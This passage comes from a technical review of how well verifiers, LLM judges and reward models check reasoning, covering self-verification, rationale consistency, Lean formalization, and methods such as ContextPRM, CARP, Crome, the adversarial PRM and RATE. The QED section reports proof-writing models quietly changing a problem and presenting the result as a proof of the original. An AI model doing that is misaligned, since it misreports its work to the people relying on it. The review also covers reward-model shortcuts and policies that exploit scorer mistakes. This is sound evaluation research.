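The formula also suggests that a model will be poor at checking its own work. If it misreads a question once, it may well misread it again and get the same wrong answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nine benchmarks with 37 models from seven families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3.

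They measured how much more accurate a policy's solutions are after a verifier filters them. *Verifier gain* is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the share of all solutions that are correct. Gain can be very different from the verifier's accuracy. If a policy is right 95 percent of the time and the verifier accepts everything, the verifier is 95 percent accurate but its gain is zero.

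The gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from models in other families. Models that solved more problems were no better at improving their own results. A model accepted another model's mistakes more often when the two models' solutions were more similar, as measured by a separate model that represents texts as lists of numbers.

Shared mistakes could produce these results even if the verifier's ability to solve problems stayed the same. Take a policy that is right 40 percent of the time and a verifier that compares answers with $s = 0.4$. If $c = 0.1$, the share of accepted solutions that are correct is

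$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.4}{0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.06} \approx 0.82,$$

which is a gain of 42 points. If $c = 0.9$, the same calculation gives 0.33, so the verifier makes the results 7 points worse.

The strength of the policies may also explain part of the difference. A strong model checking its own solutions faces a strong policy's mistakes, which Zhou and colleagues found hard to detect. When it checks solutions from other families, many come from weaker models. Lu and colleagues averaged over all the policies in each group, so their comparison doesn't separate a bias towards familiar reasoning from the difficulty of the mistakes.

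They suggest that the strongest models gained so little from checking themselves partly because these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73 percent of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1 to 2 percent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If the first check caught most of the errors, a second would find fewer, although a phrase like this doesn't prove that any real checking followed.

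Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for factual questions. A verifier can check a completed Sudoku grid against the given digits and the rules, which depends on the question but doesn't require solving the puzzle. Checking the answer to a factual question usually takes the same knowledge as answering it.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

If a verifier reaches a correct verdict but gives wrong reasons for it, the verdict is weak evidence that it checked the problem. Two Alibaba studies measured how often this happens when models judge which of two chatbot responses is better.

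Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, started from cases in which people had explained their preferences. They split each explanation into separate points and kept cases with three to seven points. The model being tested had to give five reasons for its own choice. Another language model then matched these with the human points, using each reason at most once and scoring each match from 0 to 1. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of the human points that the model's reasons recover:

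$$RC = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{H_k},$$

where $S_k$ is the best total matching score in case $k$ and $H_k$ is the number of human points.

In one case, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, each within 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both preferred the second of two responses, as the human expert did. o3 recovered three of the expert's four points (a score of 0.75), including that the first response broke the limit and never named the product. o3-mini recovered none of them, and praised the second response for its emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length.

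Across the whole benchmark, o3-mini chose the better response about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. The best of the 19 models scored only around 0.4 on that measure.

A score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60 percent of a model's reasons are wrong, because a valid reason earns nothing if the human expert didn't mention it. A model limited to five reasons also can't score above 5/7, or about 0.71, on a case with seven human points. The score is hard to interpret without knowing how well two people's reasons would match. Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model that hides its goals during training, and their results are not evidence of that.

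Their training experiment is more informative because it compares models on the same scale. They trained some copies of one model with a reward for correct verdicts alone, and others with a reward that also required their reasons to match the human ones. The table gives each model's rationale consistency.

| Training | Main benchmark | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2505 | 0.2385 |
| Verdict only | 0.2108 | 0.1677 |
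| Verdict and reasons | 0.3718 | 0.2526 |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. Rewarding the reasons as well brought that share close to zero. Yet the two trained models improved about equally at choosing the better response during training.

The models that gave better reasons also gave better verdicts on new benchmarks. Compared with training on verdicts alone, the average score across two of them rose from 76.8 to 82.9 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 80.3 to 84.6 percent for a 30-billion-parameter model. The benefit was less consistent in mathematics. The smaller model improved on the mathematics problems in both benchmarks, but the larger one fell from 95.9 to 95.5 percent on one set and stayed at 82.1 percent on the other.

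Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often a correct preference comes with a flawed critique, one that doesn't match the main points of the human critique. The figure was 26.10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.24 percent for a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model. By contrast, models solving MATH500 problems very rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning.

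The researchers attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. A judge that must choose between two responses will be right half the time by guessing. If it really sees the difference in a share $k$ of cases and guesses in the rest, the share of its correct verdicts that are lucky is

$$\frac{(1-k)/2}{k + (1-k)/2} = \frac{1-k}{1+k}.$$

With $k = 0.6$, the judge is right 80 percent of the time, but a quarter of its correct verdicts are guesses. Guessing the answer to a typical mathematics problem rarely works.

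But the mathematics result is about solving problems. A verifier that judges a mathematical solution also chooses between two verdicts, so it can be right by luck as easily as a judge of chatbot responses can. Kong and colleagues' test of advanced proofs suggests that this happens, because about a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with an inadequate explanation.

The same study shows how hard it is to check a critique automatically. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 92 percent correctly when it could compare each critique with the human one, and 73 percent when it could not. GPT-4o mini judged 27 percent correctly without the human critique. Gupta and Joshi report that some model judges even accept answers that have no content.

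### A valid proof of a different problem

In research mathematics there is often no known answer to compare with, so a verifier has to follow the argument. It may then accept a proof whose steps are all valid but which proves a different statement. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which describes an automated system for writing proofs, reports that models sometimes changed the problem slightly and presented the result as a proof of the original statement. For instance, they added an assumption, weakened the conclusion or proved only a special case.

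For example, a problem might ask for a proof that $n^2 + n$ is even for every whole number $n$. A proof might begin "Let $n = 2m$", derive $n^2 + n = 2(2m^2 + m)$, and conclude that the number is even. Each line follows from the one before, but the proof covers only even values of $n$. A verifier can find that the odd values are missing only by comparing the proof with the problem.

QED makes this comparison a separate task. Before its verifier checks any reasoning, it compares the original problem word by word with the claim the proof establishes, and rejects the proof if they differ at all. It then checks whether the proof is complete, whether its citations are accurate, and whether its parts combine into a proof of the main claim. Only proofs that pass all these checks get a line-by-line check. An and colleagues separated the tasks because a single verifier responsible for everything tended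 to miss important problems.

The word-by-word comparison would not be enough by itself, because a proof can state the theorem exactly as given and then begin "Let $n = 2m$". The later checks therefore have to confirm that the argument covers the whole claim.

In tests on 18 research projects, QED's verifier, running on GPT-5.5, accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts in the relevant fields confirmed all 17. If the 17 were independent, the true error rate among accepted proofs could be as high as about 16 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, because $0.84^{17} \approx 0.05$. The experts did not review all the rejected candidates, so the number of valid proofs among them is unknown.

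GPT-5.5 also wrote those 214 candidates. In early attempts, An and colleagues had found that a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, even when it checked them in a separate session, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' results. The later success suggests that a strict procedure can make up for some of this weakness. But An and colleagues did not test the system without the word-by-word comparison, so it is unclear how much the comparison contributed.

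### What a formal proof checker guarantees

A formal proof checker such as Lean removes the need to trust a language model's judgment of the steps. A person or a model translates the problem into a statement in Lean's formal language, then writes a proof in the same language. A small core program, the kernel, checks every inference. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms, even if the argument is unusual or badly written. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, therefore treats an accepted proof as definitive.

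Formalizing a proof can expose errors that people and language models have missed. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from Harmonic, formalized in Lean. The mathematicians later discovered that a mapping in ChatGPT's draft sent different inputs to the same output, which broke the argument. The formal proof was still valid because Aristotle had used a different mapping. The mathematicians had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics to find out what had changed.

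The guarantee covers only what the kernel has checked. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let the surrounding software report success for proofs that had not passed the ordinary kernel check. At least three supposed proofs from DeepSeek's prover depended on the bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it and released a stricter program for evaluating proofs.

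The larger gap is between the formal statement and the question. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. If Ana tried to buy 28 dollars' worth of pens with a 20-dollar note, a careless translation would make it possible to prove that her change is 0 dollars. Other translations leave out part of the task, such as finding when two sides of an inequality are equal. Some contain contradictory conditions, from which any conclusion can be trivially proved.

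Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in five widely used benchmarks and their variants. Automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with a machine-checked demonstration that something was wrong, such as a counterexample. The total includes possible faults that need human review and counts the same problem more than once if it appears in several versions of a benchmark, so it is not an error rate. The checks can't determine whether a statement has the intended meaning.

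Lean could check the proofs of Erdős Problem 728, but people had to decide which formal statement answered the question. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle had found a proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains that the problem was vague as stated on the website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. The proof settled one reading, but nobody could be sure that Erdős had meant that one. Two days later, further work with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle led to another formal proof, and mathematicians then considered the problem fully solved.

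*LeanMarathon* (2026) overstates what formal proof can do. It cites a Google DeepMind project in which only 6.5 percent of 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct", and describes this as the gap that a complete Lean proof closes. A Lean proof would rule out candidates with invalid arguments, but a candidate that correctly answers an unintended reading of a problem could still pass.

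One way to find bad translations is to try to prove them. AI systems regularly attempt to prove the statements in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems stated in Lean, and its maintainers revise a statement when a proof shows that it doesn't match the intended problem. An unexpectedly easy proof is a useful warning, but this method may miss a mistranslated statement that is hard to prove.

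## Does training for coherence or for dependence on the question transfer better?

Lean checks the steps of a proof, but people have to check that the formal statement matches the question. A learned reward model has to do both, and researchers have tried training for each. If sound links between steps look similar in law and algebra, a model trained on them should work in many subjects. If reward models go wrong because their scores depend too little on the question, training should strengthen that dependence instead.

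### Training on the link between steps

*ContextPRM* (2025) argues for training on coherence. Its model receives the question and only the last two steps, rather than all the steps so far as an ordinary PRM does, and predicts whether the transition between those two steps is sound. For the first step, the question takes the place of the previous step.

The training data were 84,098 solutions from VersaPRM, an earlier PRM for many subjects. GPT-4o-mini relabelled them, marking a step as bad if it contained an error of fact or calculation, misread the problem, didn't follow logically, or led away from the solution. It found an error in 24.7 percent of the solutions previously labelled correct. Training started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained on PRM800K.

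The test used 2,063 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering 14 subjects, with 128 solutions to each question from another Llama model. The PRM scored the solutions, and weighted majority voting picked the answer whose solutions had the highest total score. For example, if three solutions give answer A with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two give answer B with 0.8 and 0.7, B wins by 1.5 to 0.7, although a plain majority vote would pick A.

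In nine subjects far from mathematics, including law, history and philosophy, ContextPRM was 6.5 points more accurate than plain majority voting. VersaPRM gained 2.2 points over majority voting, and PRMs built for mathematics gained about 0.5. In mathematics, ContextPRM scored 2.2 points lower than VersaPRM, which the paper treats as a trade-off for generalising. With about 147 questions per subject, that is a difference of three questions, which may be due to chance.

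The training data behind the 6.5 points covered the same subjects as the test, so that figure doesn't measure transfer between subjects. A further experiment trained on one subject at a time. Training on psychology alone gave an average gain of 3.6 points over majority voting, compared with 3.4 for philosophy, 2.9 for health, 1.7 for physics and 1.2 for history. VersaPRM, which was trained on every subject, had a reported gain of 2.7 points in this comparison.

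So something learned from psychology does carry over. The paper suggests that psychology and philosophy contain more logic and history more facts, but this is an odd explanation for the poor result for physics. It also suggests, more plausibly, that the starting model had already trained on a lot of mathematics and so had less to learn from physics. The paper doesn't compare the results with an ordinary PRM trained on psychology alone, so the transfer may come more from the subject than from the focus on coherence.

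### How much of this is coherence

ContextPRM changed both the labels and the input. In the nine subjects, it improved on VersaPRM by 1.07 points with only the shorter input, by 0.84 points with only the new labels, and by 4.3 points with both. Those subjects have about 1,330 questions in total, so the standard error is up to 1.4 points. Either change alone may therefore have had no effect, but the combined gain is probably real.

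The new labels also require much more than coherence. In the pen problem where the last pen is free, "7 × 4 = 28" is a bad first step under these labels because it misreads the problem, and the model judges the step directly against the question. A model trained only for structural consistency, as Xu and colleagues define it, would accept the step.

The labels of later steps also depend on the question, because every step after a bad one gets a bad label. "50 − 28 = 22" follows from "7 × 4 = 28", but its label is bad because 28 is wrong for this question. To predict that label, the model has to detect the earlier error. ContextPRM's success is therefore poor evidence that training for coherence transfers without dependence on the question.

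### Tying the score to the question

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the idea that a response that addresses a prompt should reveal what the prompt was. They work with chatbot reward models, which train on pairs of responses, one that people chose and one that they rejected. The usual loss for a pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

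where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ that of the rejected one. Their method, CARP, adds a measure of how well a decoder can recover the prompt:

1. Lu and colleagues collected 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them newly written by different language models. The responses to a prompt share its subject but vary in length and tone.
2. They ran each response through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features with only a few active, turned the result into a list $u$.
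3. They trained a linear decoder to predict from $u$ the hidden state $x$ that the Llama model produces for the prompt.
4. The decoder's squared error, $s = \lVert \hat{L}u + \hat{b} - x \rVert^2$, where $\hat{L}$ and $\hat{b}$ are learned, measures the mismatch. A low value means that the response gives its prompt away.

The reward model then trains with the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big((r_c - r_r) + k\,(s_c - s_r)\big),$$

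where $k$ sets the strength of the new term. Suppose the chosen response leads by 1, which gives an ordinary loss of 0.313. If it also matches its prompt better, so that the new term is −1, the loss rises to 0.693 and training pushes the scores further apart. If it matches worse and the term is +1, the loss falls to 0.127 and the push weakens. In the ideal case, the reward model ends up with its ordinary score minus $k$ times the mismatch.

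Lu and colleagues trained two sizes of Gemma 2 on 70,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench. They compared CARP with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs containing responses to other prompts.

| Model size | Ordinary training | RRM | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 72.5 | 75.5 | 74.5 |
| 9 billion | 83.2 | 85.9 | 86.8 |

CARP beats ordinary training at both sizes, but it isn't clearly better than RRM. The researchers also chose $k$ using RewardBench scores, so RewardBench wasn't a properly held-out test.

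In tests of the decoder itself, it rated the chosen response as a closer match than a padded or flattering rewrite 87.7 percent of the time. But it favoured the chosen response over the rejected one only 48.7 percent of the time, and in 47 of 100 mathematics pairs. Lu and colleagues see this as a good sign that the decoder isn't just repeating the human labels. It also means that the decoder can't tell a right solution from a wrong one. For example, a question about buying pens can be inferred equally from a solution that ends in 22 dollars of change and one that ends in 24. The researchers acknowledge that the method may reward wrong answers that stay on the subject.

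*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses new training pairs instead of a decoder. Its method, Crome, starts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between chatbot responses. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter in a response, such as accuracy, and rewrites the response to make one of them better or worse. Crome then trains the reward model to score the better version higher.

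Crome also attaches pairs of responses to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. If the gap between the two scores is $\Delta$, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right],$$

which is lowest, at 0.693, when the scores are equal, and reaches 1.127 at a gap of 2. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between a response and its paraphrase, so that the two differed only in ways that shouldn't matter. Unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench.

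In the pen example, an edited pair might contain the correct solution and one with 7 × 4 = 26, and the scorer should rate the correct one higher. A tie would put the same two solutions under a question about the speed of a train, and the scorer should rate them equally. A scorer that ignores the question can't do both, because it gives each solution the same score under either question.

A shallow scorer could still do this by checking the arithmetic when the subjects match and giving every response the same score when they don't. Crome has no pairs built on answer-changing edits such as the free pen, so nothing in its added training data requires the model to work out what the question means.

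### Wrong steps written to pass

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) adapts the training data to the PRM's weaknesses by training two 8-billion-parameter Llama models against each other. The generator rewrites a correct step from the reference solution to a MATH problem, trying to introduce an error that the PRM will miss. The PRM receives the question, the earlier steps and the rewritten step.

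| Rewritten step | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

A program checks whether a generated step is wrong by comparing its algebra, numbers and units with those of the reference step, so nobody has to label steps by hand. Half of the PRM's training examples are reference steps, and the rest are wrong steps from current and earlier versions of the generator.

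One problem shows how the errors change during training. A die has the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The chance of a 2 on the second roll is 2/9.

- After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces.
- After 1,000, it doubled *every* number following an odd roll.
- After 3,000, it correctly found the chances of a 2 in the two cases, 2/6 and 1/6, but took their plain average, 1/4, even though an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one.

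The error at 1,000 steps is especially useful for training because its arithmetic is correct and only the question shows that the even numbers should have stayed the same. A scorer that compared subjects and numbers would probably miss it. Juneja and colleagues give this error as an illustration and don't count how many of the generated errors are misreadings.

The PRM might instead learn to tell human writing from machine writing, because the correct steps come from MATH's reference solutions and the wrong ones from a language model. That shortcut wouldn't help in the tests, where language models write all the candidates. Training also pushes the generator to copy the reference style, since its reward is higher when the PRM can't identify its steps.

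### Gains away from the training data

Crome and the adversarial PRM produced a similar pattern. The table compares Crome with RRM; both are 9-billion-parameter Gemma models that compare two responses directly. It compares the adversarial PRM with ReST-MCTS, which was the strongest of the other trained PRMs and gets its labels from a search through possible solutions. The figures for these two PRMs are averages over four policies, with the PRM choosing among up to five candidates for each step.

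| New method | Test | Similar to training data? | Comparison model | New method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crome | UltraFeedback | Yes | 75.2 | 74.0 |
| Crome | RewardBench | No | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Crome | reWordBench | No | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| Adversarial PRM | MATH500 | Yes | 89.3 | 88.5 |
| Adversarial PRM | JEEBench (engineering entrance exam) | No | 64.6 | 67.7 |
| Adversarial PRM | OlympiadBench | No | 73.4 | 78.6 |
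| Adversarial PRM | SciBench (college science) | No | 56.9 | 58.4 |

Both methods do slightly worse on material like their training data and better on other material. Removing a shortcut would have this effect, because relying on a cue that predicts the labels in one dataset raises scores there and lowers them where the cue no longer predicts the labels. Judges trained on their reasons as well as their verdicts also showed most of their advantage on new benchmarks.

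Crome's gains may also come partly from Gemini's judgment, since Gemini writes the extra training pairs and is much stronger than the model being trained. When Srivastava and colleagues used the weaker Gemma 3 27B instead, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Much of the benefit therefore depends on the model that writes the pairs.

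The three stronger policies scored above 90 percent on MATH500, which left the adversarial PRM little room to raise their scores. But the weakest policy scored about 80 percent, and the adversarial PRM didn't raise its score either.

Juneja and colleagues overstate the size of their gains. They report a 5.3-point advantage over ReST-MCTS on JEEBench, but their individual results show an average advantage of 3.1. They report 3.4 points overall, but their results on the five mathematics benchmarks give 2.3. One of the averages they print for ReST-MCTS is 72.6, but the five scores beside it average 79.9. On SciBench, the weakest policy did better with a prompting method without a trained PRM (47.6 percent) than with the adversarial PRM (43.2 percent).

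The adversarial PRM was also used to train a policy with 12 billion parameters. Rewarding only correct final answers gave 80.0 percent on MATH500 and 48.2 percent on JEEBench. Adding the PRM's scores to the reward raised these to 86.8 and 58.6, compared with 83.0 and 51.6 for ReST-MCTS. Training a policy is a harder test of a PRM than choosing among a few candidates, but the reward still included the answer check, which limits how far the policy can exploit the PRM's mistakes.

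### Averaging out a suspect feature

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, leave the PRM as it is and correct its scores. They suppose that some feature $Z$, such as a stock phrase, is common in certain reasoning steps and also attracted high labels in the training data. If $X$ is the reasoning and $Y$ its label, a model trained on such data learns

$$E[Y \mid X] = \sum_z E[Y \mid X, Z = z]\, P(Z = z \mid X).$$

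Backdoor adjustment is a standard method in causal inference for removing the influence of a common cause. It replaces the last factor with the overall frequency of the feature:

$$E[Y \mid do(X)] = \sum_z E[Y \mid X, Z = z]\, P(Z = z).$$

Suppose a step would score 0.9 with the feature and 0.5 without it, and the feature occurs in 20 percent of steps. The adjusted score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, whether or not the step has the feature.

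To find suspect features, Song and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the PRM's hidden states from about 190,000 steps in solutions to GSM8K and MATH training problems. They looked for features whose activity differed strongly between wrong steps with high scores and all other steps. They then rescored each step with those features set to a range of values and averaged the scores, weighted by how often each value occurs.

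In one example, a solution treated a triangle's area as its perimeter. The adjustment lowered that step's score from 0.813 to 0.618, and the search switched to a correct solution. Accuracy, averaged over three policies and two PRMs, rose from 57.3 to 60.2 percent on MATH and from 77.9 to 79.5 percent on GSM8K. The adjustment lowered the scores of wrong steps that had been rated highly by about 0.04 on average and hardly affected other steps. Adjusting random features had almost no effect on either group.

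This control shows that the chosen features matter, but not that they are stylistic. Every step in the first group has a high score, while the comparison group includes low-scoring steps. A feature that rightly raises the score, such as one for well-formed algebra, could therefore also differ between the groups. Comparing wrong steps with correct steps that scored equally high would avoid this problem.

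The formula also doesn't quite fit the method. Backdoor adjustment assumes that the feature can vary while the reasoning stays the same, but the PRM computes the feature from the reasoning, so holding the reasoning fixed also fixes the feature. Song and colleagues edit the PRM's internal state, which can be useful but doesn't estimate a causal effect. And because the features came from the training problems of the same two datasets used for testing, the results provide no evidence about unfamiliar problems.

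### What a better matcher could have scored

Nearly all of these results come from choosing among responses to the same question. On that task, the reward models that Xu and colleagues tested kept most of their benefit even without the question. Most of the gains could therefore have come from a reward model getting better at detecting faults within a solution, without getting better at using the question.

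Gains on RewardBench are especially weak evidence of better mathematical reasoning because its correct and incorrect mathematics solutions differ in format. CARP's largest gain at 9 billion parameters was in RewardBench's reasoning category, from 82.9 to 89.9 percent, but RRM scored higher, at 91.4 percent. Crome is less likely to be relying on format, because it improved on reWordBench, which changes wording and layout.

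Only CARP's evaluation directly tested for a mismatch between the response and the prompt. Lu and colleagues compared a lengthened response that stayed on topic with another long version that drifted off topic. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model preferred the on-topic version 50.0 percent of the time, and the CARP model preferred it 64.2 percent of the time. The CARP model does use the prompt better, but a model could achieve this improvement just by comparing the topic of the response with that of the prompt.

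None of the five studies tested its model on edits that change the answer. *ContextPRM* also did not repeat its vote with the questions deleted, which would have shown how much of the 6.5-point gain came from coherence alone.

### Whether the two positions conflict

The studies behind the two positions argue against different alternatives. *ContextPRM* contrasts coherence with knowledge of a particular subject, and it still labels solutions incorrect if they misread the problem. CARP and Crome contrast dependence on the question with a preference for long or flattering responses. All three would, by their own standards, reject a coherent solution to the wrong problem. The positions would conflict only if a model were trained to accept such solutions, and none of these studies trained one.

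The two kinds of training also address different faults. The data used to train mathematical PRMs contains few arguments from law or philosophy, so training on the links between steps in those subjects may well help. Chatbot reward models tend to score longer answers higher, and tying the score to the prompt works against that. ContextPRM shares no benchmark with CARP or Crome, so comparing its 6.5-point gain with theirs can't show which approach transfers better.

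A reward model for mathematics needs both abilities, and the adversarial method can train both, so no one has to choose between them. Its generator earns reward for any error the PRM misses, whether a wrong sum or a misread condition. But the PRM learns only from errors that the generator can write. Juneja and colleagues found that the PRM still accepted solutions that used a theorem without meeting its conditions. One solution applied the alternating series test, which requires the signs to switch at every term, to a series whose signs stay the same for several terms at a time. They suspect that their 8-billion-parameter generator was too weak to produce many errors like this.

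## Which evaluation can tell problem understanding from pattern matching?

An evaluation can distinguish problem understanding from pattern matching only if a scorer that checks solutions against the problem would outperform one that has learned what correct solutions look like. Many common tests of reward models don't meet this condition. The table lists what a good result from each method rules out.

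| Method | A good result rules out | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Random scoring | Cues that the benchmark shares with the training data |
| Best-of-N gain | A scorer that can't rank the candidates | Whether the question affected the ranking |
| Question removal (large drop) | The form scorer | Whether the drop is just a reaction to an odd input |
| Edits to the question's numbers | The form scorer | The matching scorer |
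| Answer-changing edits that keep the numbers | The form and matching scorers | Learned reactions to particular phrases |
| Consistent errors | A scorer that only compares numbers | Whether the scorer uses the question |
| New problems with expert step marks | Memorised solutions | Whether novelty or difficulty caused the failures |
| Checks of stated reasons | Many of the lucky verdicts | Whether the reasons determined the verdict |
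| Internal analysis with patching | Components that have no effect on the score | Whether the same components matter on other problems |
| Training against the score | Faults that a policy finds easily | Faults that this policy didn't find |

Accuracy can also hide a complete failure on one kind of problem. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used language-model judges to train policies that answer factual questions or abstain. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The policy trained with that judge refused to answer 98 percent of new questions about such capitals, but overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal this. Similarly, a reward model could do well on a benchmark and still accept every solution that overlooks an exception in the question.

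A model's accuracy at judging expert-marked steps should be compared with that of a verifier that accepts every step. Such a verifier is right only about the correct steps, so its accuracy equals the share of steps that are correct. Pandit and colleagues had three frontier models check their own solutions, and each consistently judged a larger share of steps accurately than it had got right when solving. They take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving, but it shows only that the models did better than accepting every step.

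The most direct way to test whether a scorer uses a question's meaning is to edit the question so that the correct answer changes but the numbers stay the same. Like any edit, though, this may change more than the experimenter intended.

### RATE and the rewrite of the rewrite

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses the unintended changes that can occur when responses are edited. It estimates the causal effect of an attribute, such as length, on a reward model's score, which is the average amount the score would change if only that attribute changed.

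Long responses may differ from short ones in other ways, so comparing their average scores doesn't measure the effect of length alone. A language model can rewrite each response to change its length, but it tends to change other things too. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos even when told to change nothing else.

Suppose a reward model gives every solution 5 points, plus 0.5 if it is long and 1 if its notation is tidy, so the true effect of length is +0.5. All the original solutions have untidy notation, and the rewriter always tidies it.

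| Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Long, untidy: 5.5 | Short, tidy: 6.0 | Long, tidy: 6.5 |
| Short, untidy: 5.0 | Long, tidy: 6.5 | Short, tidy: 6.0 |

Comparing each original with its rewrite gives an effect of 5.5 − 6.0 = −0.5 for the long solution and 6.5 − 5.0 = +1.5 for the short one. If 80 percent of the solutions are long, the average effect is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 1.5 = −0.1, so length seems to lower the score slightly. The errors would cancel only if half of the solutions were long.

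RATE compares the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite. In both rows, the long version scores 6.5 and the short one 6.0, which gives the correct effect of +0.5. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so both are tidy and the effect of tidying drops out. For a response $y$ that has the attribute, the estimate is

$$\delta = R(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y, 0), 1)) - R(x, \mathrm{Re}(y, 0)),$$

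where $R$ is the reward and $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ is a rewrite that removes the attribute if $w = 0$ and adds it if $w = 1$.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a case where they could be fairly sure of the true effect. They added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel, then estimated the effect of starting with a vowel, which should be about zero. In one example, the original review scored −7.6, while the rewrite and the rewrite of the rewrite both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the vowel seem to lower the score by 2 points. RATE compares the two rewrites and correctly finds no effect. As the researchers added more typos, the error in the single-rewrite estimate grew, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

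The correction also matters for real reward models. On several leading ones, comparing averages gave much larger length effects than RATE did, so some of the reported preference for long answers may come from other differences between long and short responses. *DynaCF* (2026) measures reliance on shortcuts by removing features such as formatting or wordiness from the preferred response and recording how much that response's lead over the rejected one changes. Because it uses single rewrites, any other change the rewriter makes can also count as reliance on the shortcut.

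RATE's guarantee requires that the unintended changes not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply add to the effect of the attribute. Rewrites that change correctness are likely to violate the first condition. Altering a single digit can make a correct solution wrong, but making a wrong solution correct requires solving the problem and may change the whole argument.

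Editing the question avoids this difficulty, because a solution can go from right to wrong without any change to its text.

### Measuring the response to an edit

Take a question $x$, a correct solution $y$, and an answer-changing edit that turns $x$ into $x'$. Let $D$ be the scorer's acceptance rate with the original question minus its acceptance rate with the edited one:

$$D = P(\text{accept} \mid x, y) - P(\text{accept} \mid x', y).$$

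If a scorer accepts 92 of 100 solutions with the original questions and 12 with the edited ones, $D$ is 0.80. If a reward model returns a number, the experimenter has to choose the acceptance threshold beforehand, using other problems. $D$ is positive only if the scorer accepts more solutions with the original questions than with the edited ones, whereas the absolute change in score that Xu and colleagues measured also counts changes in the wrong direction. Measuring $D$ requires only correct solutions, so nobody has to mark wrong steps.

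$D$ has the same form as Youden's index $J$, which is the share of correct solutions accepted minus the share of wrong solutions accepted. Gupta and Joshi use $J$ to describe how noisy rewards affect training. Suppose a share $p$ of a policy's solutions to a problem are correct, and the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. On average, correct solutions then score $(1 - p)J$ above the group's average and wrong ones score $pJ$ below it. With $p = 0.5$ and $J = 0.8$, the average scores of correct and wrong solutions are 0.8 apart. With $J = 0$, the algorithm has no tendency to favour correct solutions.

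A low $D$ for one kind of edit therefore suggests that training would do little to discourage the corresponding misreading. Edits that keep the numbers but change something else, such as a quantifier like "for every", can imitate the altered problems that An and colleagues found in machine-written proofs.

### What each scorer predicts in four cells

The full test measures $D$ for edits that change the numbers and edits that keep them, on familiar problems and on unfamiliar ones of the same difficulty. In the pen problem, raising the price from 4 to 5 dollars changes a number, and making the last pen free keeps the numbers.

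A fourth possibility is a *phrase scorer*, which would compare numbers like the matching scorer but would also have learned how common phrases affect an answer. After enough shopping problems, it would link "the last one is free" with subtracting one item, so it would catch the mistake in Ana's change. But it would miss a condition that has the same effect in an unfamiliar setting.

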